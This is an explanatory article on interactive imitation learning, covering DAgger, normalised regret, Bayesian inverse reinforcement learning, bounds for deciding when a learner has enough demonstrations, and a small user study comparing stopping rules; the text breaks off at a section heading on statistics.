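# Human evaluation of learned policies versus proxy metrics in interactive imitation learning

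## What is being checked when a learned policy is compared with what a person intended?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot or program learns a task from a teacher's examples instead of by trial and error. The teacher is usually a person but can be another program. In *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics*, Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) avoid the more common word "expert" and point out that what a teacher shows need not be expert. The method suits tasks that are easy to show but hard to specify. For example, most adults can drive round a parked lorry, but hardly any could write a formula that scores every possible way of doing it.

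In behaviour cloning, the simplest version, engineers record the teacher at work and fit a rule that predicts the teacher's action from the situation. The teacher takes no further part. Interactive imitation learning keeps the person involved while the learner (the robot or program) is still training. In the usual course, as Welte and Rayyes (2025) describe it in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, the learner starts from recorded examples, then acts in the real world while a person corrects its mistakes as they happen. The learner can ask for more data when it is unsure, or the person can supply it unasked. Robot builders now do this routinely. *DeMaVLA* (2026) describes a clothes-folding robot whose operator watches it work and takes control when its behaviour looks unsafe, unstable or clearly poor.

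At the end of such training, someone has to check whether the learner does what the person meant. They can show people its behaviour and ask them to judge it, or compute a proxy metric, which is a number that stands in for a person's judgement. These two checks might disagree.

Researchers break a task into steps. At each step the learner is in a state (for a car, its lane and the position of nearby traffic) and takes an action, which leads to the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. A policy is a rule that determines which action the learner takes in each state, or how likely it is to take each action.

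### Why a policy drifts away from its recordings

The interactive approach goes back to DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), an algorithm from Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It addresses a problem with learning only from recordings of a teacher. Recordings of a competent driver show almost only the states a competent driver gets into, with the car near the middle of its lane. When a policy fitted to those recordings makes a small error, the car edges towards the kerb. No recording shows what to do there, so the next prediction is likely to be worse, and the car moves even further from the recorded states. According to Ross and colleagues, a policy that errs with probability ε in the teacher's states can make as many as T²ε mistakes over a run of T steps. With one error in a thousand and a run of 100 steps,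 that is up to 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would average 0.1.

DAgger collects the missing states. The learner fits a policy to the teacher's demonstrations and runs it, and the teacher then reviews the states it visited. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the teacher as asking whether they agree with each action and, if not, what the right one was. The learner adds the answers to all the earlier data, fits a new policy to the whole collection, and repeats the cycle. The extra cost then grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. The gain therefore depends on the task. u is small when a driver can recover from a steering mistake in a few steps, but when one slip ruins the run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

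Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later proved, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic penalty if it trains with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the action the teacher took. They assumed a teacher who always acts the same way in the same state, and a learner that can represent that teacher exactly with one set of parameters for every step. They also showed that interaction cannot do better without further assumptions, but they counted data in whole trajectories. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labelled states instead, and proved that interaction does better if mistakes are easy to recover from and a label given on request does not cost too much more than a recorded one.

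The results were worse for machines with continuous controls, such as a steering angle. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, found that smooth, deterministic policies learned only from recordings can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Policies that commit to several actions at once can avoid this, as can behaviour cloning when the demonstrations spread widely enough. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors.

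In open-loop evaluation, someone scores a policy's predictions on recorded data without letting it act. In closed-loop evaluation, the policy acts, and its actions affect the situations it faces next. A driving policy can do very well in open-loop evaluation and still drive into the kerb when it controls the car.

### Reward, regret and the person behind the choices

A reward function scores states or trajectories, and here it stands for what the person values. The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less. Regret is the value lost by following the learned policy instead of the best policy under the person's reward function. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide it by the regret of a policy that picks actions at random:

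normalised regret = (best value − learned value) / (best value − random value)

Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the learned policy 9.1 and the random policy 1. Regret is the gap between the best and learned policies, which is 0.9. Normalised regret divides this by the gap between the best and random policies, giving 0.9 / 9 = 0.1. A score of 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random. Regret is normalised because reward has no natural unit. Multiplying every reward by ten makes raw regret ten times larger but changes neither the best behaviour nor the normalised regret. Some papers call this measure nEVD, for normalised expected value difference.

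Nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, so inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover it from behaviour. Given what somebody did, it looks for a reward function under which those actions would have been sensible, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores well. To simplify the problem, researchers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, such as lane, collision and dirt on the road, so that the learner only has to estimate the weights.

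People also slip, so the learner needs a model of how they choose. The standard one is the Boltzmann model, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If r(c) is the reward of option c, then

probability of choosing c = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options c′ and β expresses how reliably the person picks the best. Take two options, one worth a point more than the other. At β = 0 the person tosses a coin. At β = 1 they pick the better option 73% of the time, and at β = 3 about 95%. A learner can run this backwards, giving more credence to reward functions under which the observed choices were likely. It had better not flatter its teacher: *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting β too high is particularly harmful, since the learner then reads slips as wishes.

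Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* how much human behaviour fits this formula. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do. Kinds of feedback differ in the options the person was choosing from, and therefore in what they rule out. In one of the paper's examples, a person compares a path over a rug with a path around it, and both paths end at the goal. Choosing the path around it shows that the person dislikes walking on the rug, but gives no information about the goal. A demonstration rules out more, since the person could have gone anywhere, including away from the goal. However, the learner has to guess which options the person had in mind, and a wrong guess can spoil the inference.

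### Feedback for teaching and feedback for judging

A demonstration is an action or sequence of actions that a person gives as an example of what to do. Demonstrations are mainly used for teaching, though researchers often hold a few back to test whether the policy predicts them. A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two actions or trajectories, and several comparisons can form a ranking. Both can be used to teach a policy, by fitting a reward function to them, or to evaluate one, by asking people which of two finished policies they prefer. A rating is a score that a person gives to one policy, for example from 1 to 5. Ratings are used below only for evaluation.

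Interventions, in which a person takes over from the learner during a run, are an awkward case because people use them both to teach and to judge. The corrective actions become training data, and the number of takeovers becomes a score. In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues also used the absence of a takeover as information. They assumed that a person tolerates any behaviour that is good enough and takes over once it no longer is. Under that assumption, the absence of a takeover is evidence that the driving is acceptable, which is weaker than evidence that the person would have driven the same way. A run completed after a takeover should still be recorded as assisted, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, even if the robot managed the last stretch alone.

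### Two intentions behind the same demonstrations

A gridworld is a small simulated world of square cells in which the learner moves one cell at a time. The one below has a goal, two penalty cells and nine ordinary ones. A run ends when the learner reaches the goal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary (demonstration: down) |
| **B** | ordinary | costly | costly | goal |
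| **C** | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary | ordinary (demonstration: up) |

A person gives two demonstrations, moving down to the goal from A4 and up to it from C4. They might intend to reach the goal as fast as possible, in which case every move loses 1 point. Or they might intend to reach it fast while avoiding the penalty cells, in which case a move onto a penalty cell loses 10 points and any other move loses 1. Both demonstrations are optimal under both intentions. The Boltzmann model also gives each demonstration the same probability under both intentions, whatever the value of β, so repeating the demonstrations would not help the learner tell which intention the person has.

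The two resulting policies diverge at B1, the only ordinary cell where no single move suits both intentions. From there, the hasty policy goes straight through the middle in three moves, while the careful one goes around by row A or row C in five. If the person wanted care and the learner is hasty, a run from B1 loses 21 points instead of 5, a regret of 16, whereas if the person wanted speed and the learner is careful, the regret is 2. A test that starts every run in column 4 would show no regret in either case.

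One demonstration from B1 or a comparison of the two routes would almost settle the matter. Trinh and colleagues illustrate their work with a similar puzzle, in which two demonstrations leave the learner uncertain about the relative cost of two kinds of cell and two more resolve the uncertainty.

### Driving, in a very simple form

Most driving tasks in this literature are much cruder than real driving. Trinh and colleagues used something close to a gridworld with lanes. The road has traffic, varying surface conditions and an off-road strip on either side, and its end joins its beginning so that the drive never stops. The learner can go straight, turn left or turn right, but it cannot brake. Participants wrote their own reward functions by weighting five features: each of three lanes, collisions and a patch of dirt. Someone who wants to keep to the right and avoid accidents might choose weights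 of 1, 2, 3, −10 and −5.

Ross and colleagues had the learner steer a kart in Super Tux Kart, a 3D racing game, using features of the screen image. Spencer and colleagues used a simulated and a real driving task, where the learner picked up how to avoid collisions from about a minute of human control. More elaborate simulators include CARLA, which models city traffic and the car's radar and laser sensors. Studies are hard to compare because, of the 66 test environments that Gavenski and colleagues catalogued across imitation learning, 42 appeared only once.

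### Where error enters

Some of what a person intended is lost before the learner computes anything. In the user study by Trinh and colleagues, 14% of demonstrations in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task were suboptimal. The driving figure is more telling because the participants were breaking rules they had just written themselves. The teaching method can also add errors. Spencer and colleagues note that people who label actions for a car they are not controlling respond late and then over-correct. Even flawless demonstrations can fail if they leave out the one state that matters, as the gridworld shows.

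Further errors arise between the demonstrations and the policy. The learner may drift into states the demonstrations don't cover, assume the wrong β, or choose one of several reward functions that fit the demonstrations equally well. Most technical work on imitation learning concerns this step.

The last gap is between the policy and the person's judgement of it. People judge a policy from a handful of runs or a diagram. Someone who saw the hasty policy start only from column 4 would give it full marks in good faith. Watching the learner during teaching seems to help. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), Zang, Tian and colleagues had 20 people teach a program to play a reduced version of Pac-Man. Half of those who gave all their demonstrations without seeing the program play could not estimate how good it had become. Everyone who had watched and corrected it could,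 and their verdict, roughly "pretty well, though not perfect", was consistent with its win rate of about 88 to 96 percent. The study was small and the game had an obvious score, so it provides little evidence about tasks where good behaviour is a matter of taste.

A poor rating alone does not show which of these gaps caused it. Proxy metrics have a different limitation, because many of them do not compare the policy directly with what the person intended. Prediction error compares the policy with the demonstrations, and regret under an inferred reward function compares it with the learner's interpretation of those demonstrations. Both metrics can therefore look excellent even if the person demonstrated the task badly.

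### The families of proxy metric

Gavenski and colleagues sort metrics by whether they measure the learner's behaviour, a property specific to the domain, or the accuracy of the underlying model. For a comparison with human judgement, it is more useful to sort them by what someone must already know to compute them.

| Family | What the evaluator computes | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
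| Regret | Value lost against the best policy, raw or normalised | The person's reward function, or an estimate of it |
| Collected reward | Reward per run, sometimes on a scale from a random policy to the teacher | A reward function for the task |
| Reward recovery | Closeness of the learned feature weights to the true ones | The true weights |
| Choice likelihood | Probability that the learned reward function gives to a person's choices | Choices from that person |
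| Success rate | Share of runs that reach the goal | A goal that a program can recognise |
| Distance from the teacher | Gap between the learner's and the teacher's trajectories | The teacher's behaviour in matching situations |
| Prediction error | Mismatch between predicted and recorded actions | Recordings kept out of training |
| Domain counts | Collisions, traffic offences, time to collision | A log of such events |
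| Intervention rate | How often a person takes over | A person supervising live runs |

Needing the true weights is a serious restriction. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) used three measures and states that two of them, reward recovery and a measure related to regret, require the true weights. When the person is simulated, the experimenter knows the weights because they set them. With a real person, the evaluator has to use an estimate, as Trinh and colleagues did by bounding regret across many reward functions that fit the demonstrations, or choose a family of measures further down the table.

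## How can a learner tell that it has had enough demonstrations?

A learner that asks for too many demonstrations wastes its teacher's time, and one that stops too early may act on a policy the person never wanted. The natural test would be to compute the policy's regret and stop once it is low. But regret depends on the person's reward function, which the learner cannot see. Trinh and colleagues settle for something weaker. Their learner may stop when it is confident, given the demonstrations so far, that its regret is below a limit the person has set:

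probability(normalised regret ≤ ε, given the demonstrations) ≥ α

A learner has enough demonstrations when it is confident, at a required level α, that its policy's loss is within a limit ε. This condition is called demonstration sufficiency, and α is usually 0.95. At ε = 0.3, the learner can stop once it is 95% sure that its policy loses at most 30% as much value as a random policy would.

### A spread of reward functions

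To put a probability on its own regret, the learner needs to know which reward functions the person might have and how likely each one is. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, supplies this. Instead of picking the single reward function that fits best, it spreads probability over all the candidates:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

R is a reward function, D is the set of demonstrations and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(R) is the prior, the probability of R before any demonstration, which Trinh and colleagues make equal for all candidates. P(R | D) is the posterior, the probability of R after the demonstrations. To get P(D | R), the learner uses the Boltzmann model to calculate the probability of each demonstrated action, then multiplies these probabilities. The model here uses Q(s, a) instead of r(c), the reward of an option. Q(s, a) is the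 total reward, under R, from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on.

Suppose the learner in the gridworld with two penalty cells considers only the hasty and the careful reward function, and gives each a probability of 50%. The demonstrations from A4 and C4 are equally probable under both, so they don't change these probabilities. Then the person demonstrates a move up from B1, where the possible moves are up, down and right. Moving up is a good choice for someone avoiding the penalty cells but a poor one for someone in a hurry. With β = 1, the probability of the hasty reward function falls to 18%, and a second demonstration from B1, up or down, lowers it to about 4%. A higher β means the learner assumes the person is more reliable, so it needs fewer demonstrations to become confident. With β = 3, the first demonstration from B1 alone lowers the probability to 0.5%.

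Real problems have infinitely many candidate weights and no simple formula for the posterior, so the learner draws samples from it using Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, it changes the current weights slightly at random, solves the task again with the new weights and checks how well they explain the demonstrations. It moves to the new weights if they do better, and only some of the time if they do worse. In the long run, it visits each set of weights in proportion to its posterior probability. This is slow because the learner must solve the task at every step, and Trinh and colleagues list the amount of computation among their method's limitations.

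### The bound on regret

After each new demonstration, the learner goes through the following steps:

1. It finds the most probable reward function and computes the best policy for it. This is the policy it would use if teaching stopped now.
2. It draws n reward functions, R₁ to Rₙ, from the posterior.
3. For each Rᵢ, it computes the normalised regret its policy would have if Rᵢ were the person's reward function.
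4. It sorts the n regrets from smallest to largest and reads off the one at rank k.
5. If that regret is at most ε, it stops. Otherwise it asks for another demonstration.

With 100 samples, the plain estimate of the 95th percentile of regret is the 95th smallest value, so k = 95. This estimate is above the true percentile only if at least six samples are, which happens 38% of the time, so it would usually make the policy look safer than it is. The 98th smallest regret is above the true percentile if at least three samples are, which happens 88% of the time. The 99th smallest requires only two, which happens 96% of the time. A learner that wants 95% confidence in its bound therefore has to use k = 99.

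For other sample sizes, Trinh and colleagues use a normal approximation, rounded up to the next whole number:

k = nα + 1.645 · √(nα(1 − α)) − ½

With n = 100 and α = 0.95, this gives 98.09, so k = 99. With n = 1,000, k is 961, and the safety margin shrinks from four percentiles to about one.

The 95% confidence in the bound accounts for sampling error, which the learner can reduce by drawing more samples. The 95th percentile reflects uncertainty about what the person wants, and only more demonstrations can reduce that. In the gridworld example, a hasty learner whose runs start at B1 has a regret of 0 under the hasty reward function and 16 under the careful one. If each reward function has a probability of 50%, the 95th percentile of regret is 16, however many samples the learner draws. After one demonstration from B1, with β = 1, the careful policy becomes the better guess and the 95th percentile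 drops to 2. After a second demonstration, it drops to 0 because the hasty reward function then has a probability below 5%.

### Two simpler stopping rules

Trinh and colleagues compared their rule with two they adapted from supervised learning. Under the convergence rule, the learner stops when its policy has stayed the same for p demonstrations in a row. Under the validation rule, it holds out every i-th demonstration from training and stops when its policy reproduces all the held-out demonstrations.

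Neither rule measures regret, and a bad policy can satisfy both. A policy stops changing when it is right, but also when the demonstrations contain nothing new. If the person keeps demonstrating from column 4 of the gridworld, a hasty policy will stay the same indefinitely and reproduce every held-out demonstration from that column, but the regret bound would stay high. Trinh and colleagues tested this by giving the learner only redundant or uninformative demonstrations, and the learner requested more demonstrations than it did when they were informative.

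The simpler rules can also keep the learner asking for demonstrations after its policy is good enough. A careful person at B1 has two equally good routes. If the learner's policy goes up and the held-out demonstration goes down, the policy fails validation even though its regret is zero. A mistake in a held-out demonstration can have the same effect. Validation also leaves less data to learn from, since at i = 5 a fifth of the demonstrations are not used for training. The convergence rule can delay stopping when many reward functions fit about equally well, because each new demonstration may move the learner to a different one. The policy then keeps changing even if every version of it would have been good enough.

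### Results in simulation

The main tests used four environments. Gridworld and the simple driving task have a finite number of states, and a demonstration is one action in one state. Lunar lander and Lavaworld have continuous states, and a demonstration is a whole trajectory. In lunar lander the learner lands a spacecraft, and in Lavaworld it has to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a pit of lava. The teacher was a program that picked states at random and always acted optimally.

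Trinh and colleagues scored the timing of each stop with the F1 score:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN))

TP counts the cases in which the learner stopped and its true regret was within the limit. FP counts the cases in which it stopped with regret above the limit, and FN counts those in which it continued although its policy was already good enough. A perfect F1 score is 1. With 90 correct stops, 10 premature ones and 10 missed ones, F1 would be 0.9. The experimenters could compute these values because they had set the true reward functions.

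In gridworld and driving, the regret rule scored close to 1.00 at all five limits tested, from 0.1 to 0.5. The table gives the statistical comparisons with the other two rules.

| Regret rule compared with | Measure | Gridworld and driving | Lunar lander and Lavaworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | F1 score | Higher | Higher |
| Validation | F1 score | No significant difference | No significant difference |
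| Convergence | Demonstrations needed | More (median difference 12%) | Fewer |
| Validation | Demonstrations needed | Fewer | Fewer |

Trinh and colleagues predicted that their regret rule would achieve higher F1 scores than both alternatives and need fewer demonstrations. They report that the results only partly support the first prediction. They call the evidence for the second strong, though the convergence rule needed fewer demonstrations than theirs in gridworld and driving, with a much lower F1 score. Probably the fairest summary is that the regret rule was about as accurate as validation and needed considerably fewer demonstrations, at least 25% fewer in gridworld and driving.

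The regret rule still needed many demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues also tested a variant for cases where a safe but mediocre policy already exists, in which the learner stops once it is confident of beating that policy by a given percentage. The variant's F1 scores were between 0.95 and 1.00. It needed demonstrations in 67% of all states in gridworld and driving, and about six trajectories in the continuous environments. Trinh and colleagues report that the regret rule needed a similar number. These numbers are high partly because a program chose the states at random, which is a poor way to teach. When people chose what to demonstrate, the regret rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations, and those people rated the resulting policies above 4 out of 5 on average.

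A smaller experiment mixed suboptimal demonstrations in with the good ones. The learner's accuracy stayed above 95% until about 30% of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The rate of premature stops, the more dangerous error, stayed below 5% only until about 20% were suboptimal. Noise had no clear effect on how many demonstrations the learner asked for, although a learner with an unreliable teacher ought to ask for more.

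### Older guarantees and the origin of the bound

Researchers had earlier ways to guarantee low regret, but these required enormous amounts of data. Abbeel and Ng in 2004, and Syed and Schapire a few years later, used feature counts, meaning how much of each feature a policy accumulates on average. If the learner's counts match the person's, the two policies have the same value whatever the weights are. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of random samples is likely to stray from the true average, then gives the number of demonstrations needed to estimate the person's counts. In Abbeel and Ng's version,

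m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)

where m is the number of demonstrated trajectories, k the number of features, γ the discount on later rewards, ε the permitted loss and δ the permitted chance of failure. Because ε is squared, halving the permitted loss quadruples the number of demonstrations. Trinh and colleagues worked out how many demonstrations both bounds would demand in their gridworlds at 95% confidence, depending on the limit on normalised regret:

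| Bound | Limit of 0.5 | Limit of 0.3 | Limit of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 64,963 | 180,451 | 1,624,056 |
| Syed and Schapire | 146,166 | 406,014 | 3,654,126 |

No person will give 65,000 demonstrations, let alone 3.6 million. The percentile bound needs so few because its guarantee is weaker. The Hoeffding guarantees hold for every possible set of weights, including sets that would make the person's behaviour absurd, whereas the percentile bound covers only reward functions that the demonstrations make plausible, and it relies on the Boltzmann model to determine which those are.

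Brown and Niekum (2017) introduced the idea in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They bounded raw regret but did not yet use the bound to decide when to stop. They tested it in 200 random 81-cell gridworlds, in which the learner moved in the intended direction only 70% of the time. The 95th-percentile bound overestimated the true regret by an average of 0.94 after one 100-step demonstration and 0.13 after nine. It was a true upper bound in 98% of cases. Syed and Schapire's formula would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to come as close as the percentile bound did with one.

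Their method can bound the regret of any policy, however it was produced, so they also used it to rank three ready-made driving policies. They based the ranking on one 100-step demonstration of a car changing lanes at random without hitting anything or leaving the road. For comparison, they computed a worst-case bound, the largest difference between the policy and the demonstration in any one feature count. Lower figures mean a better policy.

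| Policy | Collisions | Percentile bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the right lane and avoids cars | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road and ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The percentile bound ranked the policies correctly. The worst-case bound ranked the safe driver last, behind the one that aims at other cars. The safe driver keeps to one lane while the demonstrator used all three, and that difference outweighs the difference in collisions, which are rarer. Any metric that measures resemblance to the demonstration without accounting for the demonstrator's reasons can misrank policies in the same way.

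Later work improves on the Hoeffding rates without using a prior. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the squared error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories, and that no method can do better. This holds if the model of the person is correct and the environment is deterministic. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) proves a similar rate for the regret itself when the learner chooses the conditions under which the person demonstrates. At that rate, halving the regret takes roughly twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

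### Choosing which state to ask about

A learner can use the same samples to decide whether to stop and what to ask next. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compute the percentile bound separately for each possible starting state. The learner asks for a demonstration in the state with the highest bound, and stops when that bound is below the limit. They call the method ActiveVaR, after value-at-risk, the name for such percentiles in finance.

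An earlier method by Lopes and colleagues asked about the states where the learner was least sure which action the person would take. In one of Brown and colleagues' gridworlds, every route from the right-hand edge crosses a blue cell, so finding out how much the person dislikes blue would not change what the learner does there. The earlier method still asked about states on that edge, whereas ActiveVaR asked about a state next to a yellow cell, where the answer could change the policy. In a simulated highway task with the researchers themselves at the keyboard, the queries shifted towards rare situations as the number of initial demonstrations grew.

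How many demonstrations a learner saves by choosing its own states depends on the environment. When Trinh and colleagues let their learner do this in gridworld and driving environments, it needed 13% fewer demonstrations than with random selection, with no loss of accuracy. In one gridworld with a barrier, Brown and colleagues found that random queries took 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01. Where features are dense, almost any state is informative, so random queries do nearly as well. The advantage grows when only a few states matter, because a random choice is likely to miss them. A person choosing demonstrations might miss them too.

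*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) points out a weakness in ActiveVaR. High regret from a starting state may come from a bad decision several steps later, in which case the learner would do better to ask about that later state. Their method picks the query that should reveal most about where the policy is going wrong. The goal is a policy whose regret exceeds ε with probability at most δ. This is Trinh and colleagues' condition stated the other way round, without the normalisation.

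In gridworlds of 100 cells with only two possible starting states, a version of the method that gave more weight to the states the learner would visit reached zero regret by the 50th query, well ahead of ActiveVaR. The two methods performed about equally when runs could start in any cell of a 64-cell world. Bajgar and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the expected number of queries, the first such limit for a teacher who makes mistakes. It guarantees that the learner will finish, but it is far too loose for planning a teaching session. For 100 cells, four actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, their formula gives about 1.5 trillion queries.

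### What the bound takes for granted

All of these methods compute regret under reward functions that the learner itself has proposed. The main assumption, which Trinh and colleagues state explicitly, is that the learner and the person share the same features. The methods also treat the reward as a weighted sum of those features. Such a sum can still express a wide range of rewards if the features are right, because a feature can itself be a complicated function of the state, as Brown and Niekum note.

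Whether a learner can tell that it has had enough demonstrations depends on its model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum tested an upper bound on the learner's regret with a demonstrator who acted at random 20% of the time. The bound was highly accurate when the learner assumed a value between 1 and 10 for β, which measures how reliably the person chooses the best action. At β = 50, the learner treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bound was often lower than the true regret. A learner in that position would stop too early and report high confidence. Newer methods still have this problem. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the learner knows β, and so do Villin and colleagues in their main results. Villin and colleagues also show that a wrong value adds an error proportional to how far the person's behaviour is from optimal under the assumed model.

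β is only one number in a model that may have the wrong form altogether. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the relation between what people want and what they do is much more complicated than any of the standard models. They worked out exactly how far a person's behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward function becomes wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) they extended this to errors above a chosen size. A learner cannot easily make use of these results, since it would have to know how the person really behaves.

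A low bound also applies only to the environment in which the learner computed it. Villin and colleagues show that some differences in reward don't affect behaviour in a given environment, so no number of demonstrations there can reveal them. These differences may matter elsewhere, for example when the road becomes slippery. Villin and colleagues therefore let their learner pick the conditions for each demonstration. It learned equally transferable reward functions from up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

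### When a feature is missing

The most serious failure occurs when the person cares about something that the learner has no feature for. Suppose the learner in the gridworld can count moves but cannot tell penalty cells from ordinary ones. Once it has seen that the person heads for the goal, the only kind of reward function left is one in which every move lowers the reward by the same amount. Each of its 100 samples is then a version of the hasty reward function, and the hasty policy has zero regret under all of them. The bound is therefore zero and the learner stops, although its true regret from B1 is 16. If a careful person demonstrates the detour, the learner can only treat it as a slip. Taking more samples, setting a stricter limit or raising α would not help.

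*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a minimal example of the problem. Five cells in a row have rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, but the learner can perceive only whether it is in the middle cell. Two policies spend equal time in that cell, but one has a positive value under the true reward function and the other a negative value. The two policies are equally good under every reward function the learner can represent, and both look optimal if the learner thinks the middle cell is desirable.

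Haug and colleagues measure the danger by what they call the teaching risk. It is the length of the part of the true weights that the learner's features cannot express, with the weights scaled to a total length of 1. At 0 the learner can represent everything the person values. In the five-cell example it is 1, the maximum, because the only cell the learner can perceive contributes nothing to the reward. They proved that if the learner matches the teacher perfectly on the features it has, the true gap in value between their policies is at most the teaching risk multiplied by the distance between the policies' feature counts. Calculating the teaching risk requires the true weights, so a teacher who knew the learner's features could do it, but the learner could not.

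The same thing happens with real people. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, keeping the cup away from their bodies. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from a laptop, but none for distance from the person. Bobu and colleagues point out that tracking uncertainty does not solve this, because the learner only works out which of its candidates is most likely, without allowing for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

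They estimated β together with the weights instead of fixing it. If β is low for every candidate reward function, the person's behaviour looks close to random under all of them, and a feature is probably missing. This worked when the participants' movements fitted none of the robot's features, where the estimates were all low. But from a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. The robot inferred from one such demonstration, with high confidence, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Using all 12 demonstrations together lowered its confidence, because other participants had gone straight past the laptop.

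A stopping rule could therefore have the learner keep asking for demonstrations while the estimated β is low for every candidate. Trinh and colleagues keep β fixed, though they suggest estimating it in a calibration stage before teaching starts. The check would catch a missing feature only if the demonstrations varied enough to separate it from the features the learner already has, and it would not supply the feature. When Bobu and colleagues had another 12 people correct the arm by hand, estimating β significantly reduced regret on the tasks where the robot lacked the relevant feature. The robot improved because it disregarded corrections it could not explain and so stopped spoiling the parts of the task it already had right, but it still did not learn what the person was trying to teach it.

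## Do people agree that the policy is right when the learner says it is ready?

A policy can satisfy a bound on regret and still disappoint the person who taught it, so Trinh and colleagues tested whether theirs did. They recruited 11 people aged 18 to 55 on a university campus. Each person taught a learner six times through an online interface, once under each of the three stopping rules in both the gridworld and the driving task, without knowing which rule was running.

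The limit on normalised regret was 0.3, at 95% confidence. The convergence rule required the policy to stay the same for three demonstrations in a row. For the validation rule, the learner held back every fifth demonstration.

In the gridworld, participants saw a set of reward weights, each coloured to match a type of cell, and were told to guide the learner to the goal as fast as possible while avoiding the low-reward cells. In the driving task, they wrote their own weights and then gave demonstrations based on them. They gave one demonstration at a time until the learner signalled that it had enough. They then saw the learned policy and rated, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), how well it matched their "intended policy or reward function".

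| Environment | Stopping rule | Share of states demonstrated | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | Regret bound | 0.22 ± 0.05 | 4.31 ± 0.40 |
| Gridworld | Convergence | 0.45 ± 0.03 | 3.47 ± 0.32 |
| Gridworld | Validation | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 4.00 ± 0.53 |
| Driving | Regret bound | 0.25 ± 0.06 | 4.15 ± 0.28 |
| Driving | Convergence | 0.69 ± 0.07 | 3.00 ± 0.71 |
| Driving | Validation | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 4.00 ± 0.39 |

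The best-supported result is that the regret rule needed significantly fewer demonstrations than the convergence or validation rules in both environments. An earlier version of the work describes the gridworld as having 25 cells. At that size, people demonstrated five or six cells under the regret rule, about 11 under convergence and 16 under validation.

Trinh and colleagues also predicted that people would prefer the regret rule's policies. These policies had the highest mean rating in both environments, but the differences between the rules were not statistically significant (p was between 0.05 and 0.1 in both). With 11 participants, the study was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

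The low ratings for convergence fit the simulations, where that rule had by far the worst record of stopping at the right time. They are still surprising, because all three rules used the same learning method and more demonstrations should normally produce a better policy. In driving, people demonstrated almost three times as many states under convergence as under the regret rule, yet they rated the result more than a point lower. Chance could explain this, and so could inconsistent teaching, because contradictory demonstrations keep the policy changing, which prevents the convergence rule from stopping. People who have worked longer may also expect more. Participants did not know the name of the rule, but they could hardly miss how many demonstrations they had to give.

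A mean above 4 suggests that most people roughly agreed that the learner was ready, but it could conceal rejection by a few. For example, nine ratings of 5 and two of 1 average 4.27. In *Four Years in Review*, Schrum, Johnson and colleagues (2020) recommend reporting the median and the range for a single rating question, because the steps between the numbers need not be equal. Here the range would also have shown whether anyone thought that the learner had stopped with a bad policy.

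### Problems with the statistics

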